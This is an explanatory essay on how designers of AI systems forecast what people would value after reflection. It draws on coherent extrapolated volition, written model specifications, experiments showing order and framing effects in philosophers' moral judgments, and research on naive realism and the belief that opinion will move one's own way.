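# Biases in forecasting what other people would value after reflection

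## What it means to forecast someone's considered values

Designers of AI systems often have to guess what other people would want if those people knew more and had thought for longer. Suppose some users talk to a company's chat assistant for hours every day. A designer writes a rule that the assistant should encourage users who rely on it for companionship to see friends as well. The designer knows that some users find this irritating but keeps the rule based on a forecast, which may be mistaken, that people would endorse it if they thought about it.

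Real systems rely on forecasts of this sort. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and conduct it wants from them. The document accepts forms of reliance on Claude "that a person would endorse on reflection", such as when someone asks for a piece of code and may not want a lesson in how to write it. The passage doesn't explain how to find out what a particular person would endorse.

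Considered values are what a person would value after a stated process of learning, thinking and discussion, called the idealization procedure. The value target is the description of what an AI system should promote or respect. In the chat-assistant case, the value target includes users' lives away from the screen, and the idealization procedure is "if they thought about it". This is barely a procedure because it doesn't specify how long users would think, which facts they would have, or whether they would think alone or with others. A user may reach one view after an hour with a balanced summary of research on loneliness, and another after a month of talking it over with family.

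What a person would value after reflection can depend on the length of time alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI systems whose users' preferences shift during use, defines "reflective endorsement" as how much a person still supports the course things took, judged by that person's preferences at a final time T. Someone has to choose T, and the choice can matter because a user might resent a nudge after a week and be grateful for it after ten years, or the other way round.

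Stating the idealization procedure before anyone sees the result also helps, because otherwise a designer can tell every user who still objects that they have not reflected enough. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a related point about "intention". The word can refer to an instruction, a goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed, so people can describe almost any harmful result afterwards as unintended. Großmann also separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of discovering what people want. Forecasting is part of the epistemic problem, but choosing an idealization procedure is partly normative, since no survey can settle how much discussion is enough.

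### Four things a forecast can be about

"People would support this rule" can mean at least four different things.

| Forecast target | The question, for the chat-assistant rule | How to check the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Present views | What share of users support the rule now? | Survey them |
| Future views | What share will support it in twenty years? | Wait and survey, or look up old forecasts |
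| Views after a stated process | What share would support it after a day of balanced briefing and discussion? | Run the process with a random sample |
| Views at the ideal limit | What share would support it if they knew every relevant fact and had weighed every argument? | Nobody can |

People's future views can differ from their considered values, because twenty years give people time to learn but also bring advertising, new laws, a new generation and the effects of the AI system itself. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues against simply asking an AI to predict what civilizations will think in a thousand years. The AI's own actions would affect the answer, and even if the AI did nothing, people might by then have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. Großmann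 uses the term "performative target shift" for when a system's actions change the values by which people later judge it. If the assistant has nudged its users for twenty years and they now approve of nudging, the designer has learned little about whether the original forecast was right.

The views people hold after a specified process of reflection are the closest measurable proxy for their considered values. A deliberative poll, for instance, surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. If forecasters write down their predictions beforehand, researchers can score them, but this takes money and organization and has seldom been done. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people rarely have ready-made preferences in new contexts and instead form them through reflection, so forecasters may be predicting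 views that the process partly creates. The next section covers whether reflection has a definite outcome at all.

No one can test a forecast of what a person would value at the ideal limit of reflection. A forecaster can test nearby claims, such as that a certain fact changes minds, and extrapolate from there. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes honesty, accuracy and competence as a minimum standard for AI systems, likewise distinguishes accuracy and competence, which people can check against the outside world today, from claims about what idealized humanity would want, which they can't.

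Most of the evidence concerns present and future views. Psychologists have mainly compared people's guesses with what others think, choose or feel now, and the record on moral change consists of guesses about later opinion. These results bear on considered values because a forecast of views after a process is an estimate of present views plus an estimate of how far the process will move them. Suppose the designer believes 75% of users support the rule now and expects discussion to add 5 points. If support is actually 55% and discussion does add 5 points, the forecast will be 20 points too high, even though the designer predicted the effect of discussion correctly. The two errors can also cancel, so a poor record on present views does not prove that someone will be wrong about considered ones, but it does put the burden on them to explain why the second error should offset the first.

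### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes making the forecast itself the value target. Its first example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. The informed Fred is so similar to the actual Fred that an onlooker would say "Fred wants box B" without noticing any extrapolation.

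Then the question gets harder. What would Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, want the code of a benevolent AI to look like? He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of the difficulty:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once someone explained it. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible.
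- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated volition is.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he did not.

Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea from Fred to humankind. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Where spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

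The later account on Arbital reduces the extrapolation to three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. Nearly everyone, extrapolated this way, might want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should not interfere with that choice.

Forecasting people's considered values is meant to keep designers from writing their own values into something permanent. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks with a superintelligence might have told it to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. A better instruction would have let them benefit from whatever they would later have learned. The proposal should also give people who disagree about values something they can accept in advance, much as two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree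 on a method for settling it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the premise, treating the idea of a hidden goal for humanity as an unhelpful way to frame alignment.

Even when a machine does the forecasting under this scheme, people still choose the idealization procedure and decide whether to believe the output. If the algorithm found no coherent human wish to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making machine, the Arbital account advises suspecting the way the designers construed volition. That seems right for paperclips, but the suspicion is itself a human forecast of considered values. On a less obvious question, the same test could lead designers to reject a correct answer because it surprised them. The Arbital account recognizes a version of this problem, noting that the proposal should give programmers little opportunity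 to impose their own wishes and that checking the results may weaken that protection.

Yudkowsky recommends much more restraint when one person extrapolates another's values. A helpful friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because "our ability to extrapolate is too unreliable" and the urge to interfere in others' lives for their own good is too strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. The claim that our extrapolation is too unreliable is empirical, but Yudkowsky gives no data for it there.

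### Forecasts inside written specifications

AI companies today mostly write down the values they want their models to follow. The people writing these specifications forecast what users would endorse, but the finished rules often show no trace of the forecast. For example, "Encourage users to see friends" is worded as an instruction, so a reader can't tell that someone predicted what users would endorse, or how sure that person was.

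*Claude's Constitution* is unusually open about this in its sentence on reliance, which also leaves part of the forecasting to Claude. In each conversation, Claude has to judge which kinds of reliance the user would endorse, so the result depends on Claude's forecast as well as the authors'.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 because, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on reflection, which says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. For instance, the model can point out that a user about to send an angry email might regret it, but it may not treat its prediction as "a decision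 the user has already made". This resembles Yudkowsky's rule for friends, and it limits the harm from a bad forecast, since the user is only briefly interrupted and still sends the email. The safeguard depends on having a user there to answer, and someone writing a default for millions of users has to choose it before hearing from most of them.

Research papers are often vaguer than the companies' documents. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, drawn from work that cites four influential papers in the field. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow. They also report that 53% treated values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because their annotators agreed on that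 question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on the question about preferences. If a paper neither names a group nor describes what it means by values, readers cannot tell whose considered values the researchers had in mind, so they cannot test whether the researchers were right.

### Systematic error and noise

Suppose the designer asks colleagues what share of users would support the chat-assistant rule after a day of balanced briefing and discussion. Their forecasts average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company then runs the process with a random sample of users and finds 55% support. (The numbers are invented.)

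Each forecast equals the measured 55, plus 20 points that the colleagues share, plus a personal deviation that averages out to zero across them. The shared 20 points are systematic error: the part of forecasting error that points the same way across forecasters and does not shrink when someone averages their forecasts. The personal deviations are noise. The mean squared error of the individual forecasts is the square of the shared part plus the variance of the noise:

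20² + 10² = 400 + 100 = 500

Averaging reduces only the noise. If the deviations are independent, the average of n such forecasters has an expected squared error of 400 + 100/n. Ten colleagues bring it to 410 and a hundred to 401, but it never falls below 400. A single outsider with no systematic error and a standard deviation of 15 points has an expected squared error of 225, which is lower than any number of colleagues can reach by averaging.

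Assuming independence is also generous, because colleagues read the same articles and argue with each other. If their deviations have a correlation of 0.3, the floor rises from 400 to 430.

Adding people helps when their systematic errors differ. If the colleagues overshoot by 20 points and an equal number of outsiders undershoot by 10, the combined average is only 5 points too high, and the floor on squared error falls from 400 to 25. But if naive realism, false consensus or projection leads each member of a like-minded group to see their own view in other people, their errors will be in the same direction and averaging won't remove them.

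The group also cannot detect the problem by comparing its own forecasts, because the comparison shows the 10-point spread but not the 20-point error they share. A long meeting might cut the spread to 2 points, which would make the colleagues look far more certain while reducing the mean squared error only from 500 to 404. The company can discover the shared error only because it ran the process and measured the result, 55%. Nobody can take such a measurement for a forecast about the ideal limit.

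## Whether reflection has a definite outcome to forecast

A forecast of someone's considered values can be right or wrong only if reflection would lead that person somewhere in particular. This depends on up to three conditions:

1. Suitability: there is an idealization procedure whose result deserves to count as what the person would value.
2. Stability: the procedure gives a person roughly the same result each time, whatever order the facts and arguments happen to come in.
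3. Overlap: where designers want one value target for many people, those people's results agree closely enough to supply one.

A company that writes one rule for everybody needs overlap, though an assistant that adapts to each user doesn't. The conditions can also hold for one question but not another. For example, after any sensible reflection, nearly all users of the chat assistant might want it to keep their conversations private, while their views on being nudged toward friends might depend on whose story they heard first.

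### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. He imagines a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is stored in a known place in its code. An engineer could make the robot smarter and then check that the goal was still there. Humans have no such place, only a tangle of wants, habits and principles that partly conflict. Idealization has to turn this tangle into something coherent, so nobody can test it by checking whether it left the person's "real" values intact.

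One possible procedure for reflection is to give the person all the facts. This works well for mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol because you think it is gin. It helps less with a conflict between ends, because someone torn between solitude and company could know everything about loneliness and still be torn.

Another way to choose a procedure is to use whichever one the person trusts now. But people can also be torn about which to trust, and some would choose a procedure that shuts out unwelcome facts. Designers could instead ask which procedure the person would choose after idealization, but this is circular, because they would already need a procedure to find out. Requiring only that people approve of the procedure afterwards rules out very little, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

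Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. A forecaster might predict perfectly what she would value if she read the novel and if she didn't, and still not know which result counts as her considered values. Better forecasting can't settle this, because it depends on a decision about whether her reflection should include reading the novel.

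In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what reason there is to idealize. His target includes subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's own desires make things good for that person. Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch compares idealization to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is unclear why they should be improved first. A subjectivist who answers that uninformed desires give wrong results seems to assume that the right results exist independently of what people desire.

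Sobel replies that idealization corrects a person's picture of the options. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, and she would have to picture it accurately for her desire to be for the marriage she would actually have. Sobel compares this to a careful test to find someone's favorite ice cream flavor, in which the testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavors and vary the order. They can see why these steps improve the test without knowing in advance which flavor should win. Enoch rejected the reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

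Sobel's reply gives designers a good reason to include accurate information and, where possible, experience of the options. It doesn't settle how long people should think or how they should weigh simple principles against their intuitions about cases. Experience also has a limit, which Sobel illustrates with first kisses. Nobody can sample many possible first kisses, because after one the rest are no longer first. Similarly, a user can't compare ten years of daily companionship from an assistant with ten years without it, because living through either would change the person who then judged the other.

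Carlsmith treats his hypothetical selves as advisers whom he may or may not follow. He also allows that a vague ideal can still rule things out, because hardly any plausible version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks. Forecasters don't need to choose an exact reflection procedure if every sensible one would confirm their forecast.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation can still go wrong after the designer has chosen a procedure. Yudkowsky's terms for its difficulty, introduced above with Fred and the diamond, help describe how.

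Spread, or unpredictability, can come from chance, from facts that nobody knows or from calculations too hard to carry out. A 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow could reflect any of these. The forecaster should say 30% in each case, but more research could improve the forecast only if the uncertainty came from ignorance or difficult calculations. Spread can also shrink when the reflection procedure takes account of the kind of person someone wishes to be. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

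Muddle, or self-contradiction, can remain in a person's preferences even when a forecaster predicts perfectly. The forecaster may know for certain that Fred will be dissatisfied with or without the banana, but a designer would still have no preference of Fred's to write into a value target.

Distance is a separate matter, because a distant outcome can still be definite. At medium distance, the outcome would seem obvious to Fred in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, forecasters could not check their forecast by asking him.

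Coherence, Yudkowsky's version of overlap, requires wishes with little spread or muddle. It isn't a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Spread and distance weaken the case for promoting something more than they weaken the case for preventing its loss. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, a forecast too uncertain to justify strengthening the chat assistant's nudges could still justify keeping them easy to turn off.

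Yudkowsky calls these quantities ad hoc and does not measure them. Psychologists have measured something close to spread on a small scale, by giving people the same question and facts but varying the order or wording.

### Experiments on philosophers

The studies here test whether a little reflection, or a lot of training, gives people stable answers. They therefore bear on forecasts of what people would think after a stated process, although no one in them was asked to forecast anything.

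The most informative study is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked a random half to reflect on each case, consider arguments on both sides, and think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of it. These participants then had to wait 15 seconds before they could see the question.

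Each participant rated two moral dilemmas from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other dilemma was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person into its path.

Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, 800 people were expected to die from a disease. The safe program would save 200 of them, while the risky program had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die".

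| What the researchers measured | Result in one version | Result in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average badness of Switch, all participants | 3.2 when Switch came first | 4.2 when it came second |
| Rated Push and Switch the same, all participants | 24% when Switch came first | 45% when Push came first |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same, all participants | 46% when Switch came first | 70% when Drop came first |
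| Chose the risky program, philosophers | 32% with "saved" | 79% with "die" |
| Chose the risky program, other academics | 43% with "saved" | 83% with "die" |

The order effect was 0.62 standard deviations for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. The wording effect was larger. Since the researchers assigned the wording at random, the 47-point gap implies that, apart from sampling error, at least 47 in every 100 philosophers would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

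The reflection instructions did change how people answered. Median time on the first dilemma doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds, and the share of participants who rated their two dilemmas the same fell from 54% to 39%. But the order and wording effects were no smaller.

Even 98 seconds is very little reflection, so the results on expertise matter more for considered values. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or who said they already had stable opinions, showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two dilemmas the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That comparison included only 99 people, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more prone to order effects, but it gives no sign that years of thinking about ethics had protected them. Those years of study also differ from a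 process designed to help someone settle a question.

The wording effect could be rational if, as the psychologist David Mandel has suggested, people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should have produced the same pattern when participants saw the scenario second. Instead, choices moved closer to an even split when participants had already seen a similar scenario with the opposite wording. What people would choose on reflection may therefore depend on whether they have seen one wording or both.

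Philosophers' views on general principles were more stable than their verdicts on cases. An earlier study by the same researchers, from 2012, tested support for the doctrine of double effect, here the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Support was 62% when philosophers saw the dilemmas in one order and 46% when they saw them in the other. The larger study found almost no difference, 59% against 62%. This stability is encouraging for designers, whose value targets consist largely of principles. However, seeing Drop rather than Push did affect philosophers' views on a principle about harming people face to face. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% called such harm morally better than impersonal harm, against 22% of those who had seen Push.

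In a later preregistered experiment, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) broadly confirmed the result for cases. They adapted five known biases to moral scenarios and tested them on expert moral philosophers and laypeople. Across the five scenarios, the manipulation affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease scenario again gave the biggest effect. Philosophers seemed to do better in a scenario about diverting a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman, where only laypeople responded significantly to whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the one. When Schwitzgebel asked about this result, Wiegmann acknowledged that it would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

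Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether reflection changes laypeople's judgments. Across five studies they tried a forced delay, payment, a request for reasons and a task meant to prompt analytic thinking. They summed up the results as "Nothing mattered". Their cases concerned knowledge and what names refer to, so the results provide little direct evidence about moral values. The studies also tested only careful solitary thought. Some philosophers hold that reflection requires dialogue, in which someone varies the examples and draws out their implications. Most idealization procedures that designers have in mind include this kind of discussion.

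The moral experiments probably overstate how unstable people's values are in general, because researchers chose dilemmas on which they knew or expected that answers would shift. But the experiments do show that a person can be well informed, highly trained and confident that their opinion is settled, and still give an answer that depends on the order of the questions.

### Whether different people's results overlap

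*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, argues against expecting much overlap. They ask how likely "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence) is. It would occur if, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power came to understand accurately what makes the future good and were significantly motivated to pursue it. In an earlier essay they had argued that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, so even a small remaining disagreement could lose much of it. Agreement on a rule for a chat assistant requires much less convergence than this.

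The best case that people's values would converge after reflection starts with the fact that many moral disagreements are partly factual. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could correct their factual mistakes, as well as errors of reasoning that they would recognize once shown. It could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. Since people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, they might agree on much more without their mistakes of fact and reasoning.

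Forethought accepts that AI would probably improve people's reasoning but doubts that this would lead them to agree. Health and wealth are useful for almost any aim, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people would want once they had plenty. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. With far more power, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss containing few preferences, which the second could regard as a bad outcome. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

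The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 meters must be near each other, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. How well this comparison fits depends on whether reflection pulls people toward a common point. If each step moves a person's view by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the steps simply add up, the gap between two people after 100 steps has a standard deviation of √(2 × 100), or about 14. Now suppose shared facts and human concerns also remove a tenth of each person's distance from a common point at every step. The standard deviation of the gap then levels off at √(2 / (1 − 0.9²)), or about 3.2, however long they walk. Nobody has measured which model is closer to real moral reflection over long periods.

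The argument then depends on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If it is, Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct view may seem alien to them. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require them to make sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth without changing how they act.

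If realism is false, people can more easily be motivated by their own values, but they have less reason to converge on the same ones. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently. The essay calls these choices "free parameters". The idealization procedure also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions and how far people are willing to move from their starting views.

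This argument against agreement is convincing when the agreement would have to cover a detailed plan for the whole future. It is weaker against broad agreement on a limited question, because people can leave many of the free parameters unsettled and still reject the same options. It also rests mainly on the lack of any known reason why people would converge, so evidence of such a reason could overturn it.

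A forecaster can look for that evidence without first deciding whether moral realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a short blog post, proposes studying which arguments people would accept and what conclusions they would reach. It distinguishes whether some series of arguments would lead everyone to the same conclusion from whether only one such series exists. If there are several, each might convince everyone but lead to a different conclusion. A company could then run its process, see its users agree, and wrongly infer that reflection had only one possible outcome.

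### Forecasting a range of outcomes

The earlier calculation, which gave the colleagues' forecasts a mean squared error of 500, treated the measured 55% support for the chat-assistant rule as fixed. Suppose instead that 55% is the average over many equally faithful runs of the process, with different moderators and a different order of material, and that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. If this variation is independent of the forecasters' errors, their expected squared error for a new run is:

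500 + 8² = 564

Even someone who knew the average was 55% would have an expected squared error of 64. A single miss of 8 points would therefore be no sign of bias. The company would have to run the process more than once to separate bias from instability.

The same applies to forecasts about one person. Suppose a user would endorse the rule in 7 out of 10 faithful runs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting endorsement as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30, even though endorsement is the more likely outcome.

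Sometimes a population is easier to forecast than its members. If researchers gave half of a large group Switch first and the other half Push first, about 35% should rate the two dilemmas the same, judging by Schwitzgebel and Cushman's figures. That percentage could be steady from one group to the next even though many individuals would have answered differently in the other order. The percentage would also depend on the even split, so the forecaster has to state the split as part of the procedure.

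"Users would endorse this on reflection" is too vague to score. A usable forecast might be: "After a day of balanced briefing and small-group discussion, with the order of the material randomized, there is an 80% chance that between 40% and 70% of adult users would support the rule." If the designer can't decide between a day of discussion and a month, each needs its own forecast, because a single averaged percentage would hide a choice about values. An average can also mislead within one procedure. If support would be 35% when users hear first from people the assistant helped, and 75% when they hear first from people who became isolated, a forecast of 55% would be wrong for both orders.

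## Naive realism and the expectation that others will come to agree

The designer of the chat assistant presumably thinks it is right to nudge lonely users toward friends, and could easily conclude that users would agree if they thought about it. That conclusion rests on what psychologists call naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are, so informed and reasonable people will agree. Naive realism is separate from moral realism, since someone who denies that there are moral facts can still expect every sensible person to end up agreeing with them.

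The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set out naive realism in 1996 as three tenets, which Rogers et al. (2017) summarize in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*:

1. I perceive the world objectively.
2. Other rational people must see it as I do.
3. People who disagree with me are uninformed, irrational or biased.

In Ross and Ward's second tenet, the naive realist expects other people to agree, provided that they have the same information and interpret it rationally. An idealization procedure is meant to roughly meet that condition. A naive realist can therefore accept that most users dislike a rule today and still feel sure that those users would endorse it on reflection.

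### From "I am right" to "they will agree"

Applied to considered values, the tenets invite this inference:

1. My view on this question is correct.
2. Reflection removes error.
3. So people who reflect will reach my view.

The expectation that others will come to agree is sometimes sound. A pharmacist who knows that a batch of medicine is contaminated can forecast that patients who want it now would refuse it once they saw the laboratory results, because she has good grounds for her belief and the evidence that convinced her would also convince them.

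How far the inference holds depends on two probabilities. Take a question with two possible answers. Let r be the probability that the forecaster's answer is correct, and t the probability that reflection leads another person to the correct answer. If these are independent, the probability that the other person ends up agreeing with the forecaster is:

rt + (1 − r)(1 − t)

The second term covers cases where both are wrong. With r = 0.95 and t = 0.9, the probability of agreement is 86%. With r = 0.6 and the same t, it falls to 58%. If reflection is no better than chance (t = 0.5), the probability is 50% however reliable the forecaster is.

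Suppose the designer has an opponent who thinks the assistant should never nudge anyone. Each is 95% sure of being right, and both accept that t = 0.9, so each forecasts an 86% chance that a given user would come to agree with them. These chances add up to 172%, but they can't exceed 100% in total, so on average the two forecasts are 36 points too high. The designer can't tell from the disagreement which of them is mistaken, and her certainty doesn't help because her opponent is just as certain. To trust her own view, she needs a reason that her opponent couldn't give just as easily, such as test results or a record of successful forecasts.

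The inference can also fail when the forecaster is right. Someone may correctly believe, from long experience, that they are happier with a few close friends than with a large circle, while another person's considered values favor the large circle. The first premise is then true only of the forecaster. A forecast can succeed even when the forecaster's view is wrong, if the people reflecting share the mistake and the procedure never exposes it.

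The third tenet makes these failures hard to notice because it offers a reason why anyone would still disagree. Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, a report of a talk by Ross, describes people who believe their opponents would agree if they listened. When the opponents listen and still disagree, these people conclude that the opponents are biased. According to the introduction to You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of a podcast interview with Ross, he and Ward concluded that naive realists enter political arguments expecting open-minded discussion to narrow the disagreement quickly, but usually soon lose that confidence. Their expectation is a forecast of people's views after a process, though a very loosely specified one.

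People can also misjudge how far apart they are to begin with. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared opposing groups' views of the abortion debate and a racially charged incident in New York with the views each side attributed to the other. The groups did differ, but partisans usually overestimated by how much. This error can partly offset excessive faith that discussion will bring agreement.

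### Predictions that opinion will move one's own way

Belief in a favorable future is the expectation that other people's views will move toward one's own over time. Rogers et al. introduced the term and predicted that the effect would be larger than the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view think it is more common than people who reject it do. They predicted this because nobody can observe the opinions of future people, and because the coming years would give people who disagree a chance to "discover" the truth. The second reason is the inference described above, with time in place of reflection.

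In their first study, 254 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, gave their own views on nine topics, including abortion, climate change, Donald Trump, basketball and soda. They also predicted how opinion on these topics would change, in most cases over the next 20 years. Of the participants who wanted legal abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% predicted that more Americans would come to prefer easier access, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to obtain.

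The share of participants whose prediction favored their own side ranged from 64% for basketball to 91% for Trump. Rogers et al. compared these shares with the 50% they expected from chance, but that benchmark is too low for some topics. On abortion, 81% made a prediction that favored their own side. A shift toward easier access was predicted by 91% of those who favored it and 47% of those who opposed it, which implies that about 74% of the sample favored easier access and about 80% of all participants predicted the shift. If participants' own views had made no difference and 80% of each side had predicted this shift, 64% would still have made a prediction that favored their own side. The gap between 91% and 47% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many people were on each side. The two sides' predictions differed in this way on all nine topics.

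In the second study, 602 Mechanical Turk workers gave numerical estimates of the share of people taking the survey who supported Trump and the share of Mechanical Turk workers who would support him a year later.

| Average estimate of support for Trump | Now | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 49% | 57% |
| Trump detractors | 37% | 29% |

The gap between the groups grew from 12 points to 28. Rogers et al. did not check what happened a year later, but because the two average forecasts are 28 points apart, they must have missed the actual level of support by at least 14 points on average. The expected changes also cancel when the groups are given equal weight, so the combined estimate is 43% both now and in a year. A team of only supporters or only detractors would not have had this correction.

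The effect persisted when participants had money at stake. The researchers promised half of them a bonus that grew by a cent for each percentage point by which support rose, and the other half a bonus that grew as support fell. Anyone who estimated their bonus to within five cents would earn an extra dollar. People tended to predict whichever change would pay them, but supporters were still more optimistic about Trump's future than detractors under both payment schemes. Scores on a general optimism questionnaire did not predict how large a bonus people expected when their bet matched their politics.

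In the third study, conducted outside the United States, participants in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom described themselves as left, right or in the middle and said which of these most of their fellow citizens would choose in 20 years. Overall, 62% named their own position, but in the Netherlands only 45% did, and the predictions of the left, right and middle groups there did not differ significantly. This question was a weaker test than the others because it did not ask about change. A centrist who thought that most people were already centrists and would remain so counted as believing in a favorable future.

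The fourth study comes closest to testing naive realism as the cause. The 277 participants left after exclusions said whether they preferred Apple's or Android's phone software. The researchers then asked some of them to write two or three sentences on why a sensible person might prefer their own choice, and the others to do the same for the opposite choice. People who defended their own choice rated the question as more objective (50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 40 for the others). They were also more likely to predict that their choice would be the more popular one in five years (85% compared with 70%).

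This result fits the idea that people expect others to come to agree with them when they think the question has a right answer. But writing about the other side also brings its merits to mind, so perceived objectivity may not explain the whole difference. Every group did the writing, so it is unclear whether defending one's own choice raised the figure or considering the opposite, a possible remedy, lowered it. The result also may not extend to moral convictions, which are very different from a preference for a phone.

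In one further study, 96% of the people who expected opinion on same-sex marriage or recreational marijuana to move their way also expected the law to follow. The average was 57% for military spending and surveillance by the National Security Agency, which participants considered less responsive to public opinion. In another study, in June 2014, the researchers helped the Democratic Governors Association send fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses. The version citing a poll in which the party's candidate for governor of Florida was ahead brought in 145 donations, and the version citing a poll in which he was behind brought in 196. This suggests that people do less when they expect to win, though the emails changed beliefs about a coming election rather than about whether opponents would change their minds.

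These predictions all concern people's future views rather than the values they would hold after reflection, and the researchers did not check any of them against what happened. A participant who expected support for abortion access to grow may have been thinking only of younger voters replacing older ones. People might rely even more on their own views when predicting the results of reflection, because reflection, unlike the passage of time, is supposed to remove error, but Rogers et al. did not test this.

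### What people value "deep down"

A forecast of what someone would value after reflection is partly a claim about what they are like now. A designer who says that users would endorse a rule if they thought about it usually means that something in them already favors it. People make a similar judgment when they talk about someone's true self, meaning what that person is "deep down" rather than how they now act or feel.

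In *The True Self*, a review of this research, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman use Ebenezer Scrooge as an example. The miser and the joyful humanitarian are both Scrooge, but readers conclude that the second is the real one. According to the review, people treat moral traits as the core of the true self and assume by default that the true self is good, in others as well as themselves. The review also describes this pattern as stable across cultures, but Strohminger acknowledges in *A friendly desultory philippic* that several critics questioned this claim.

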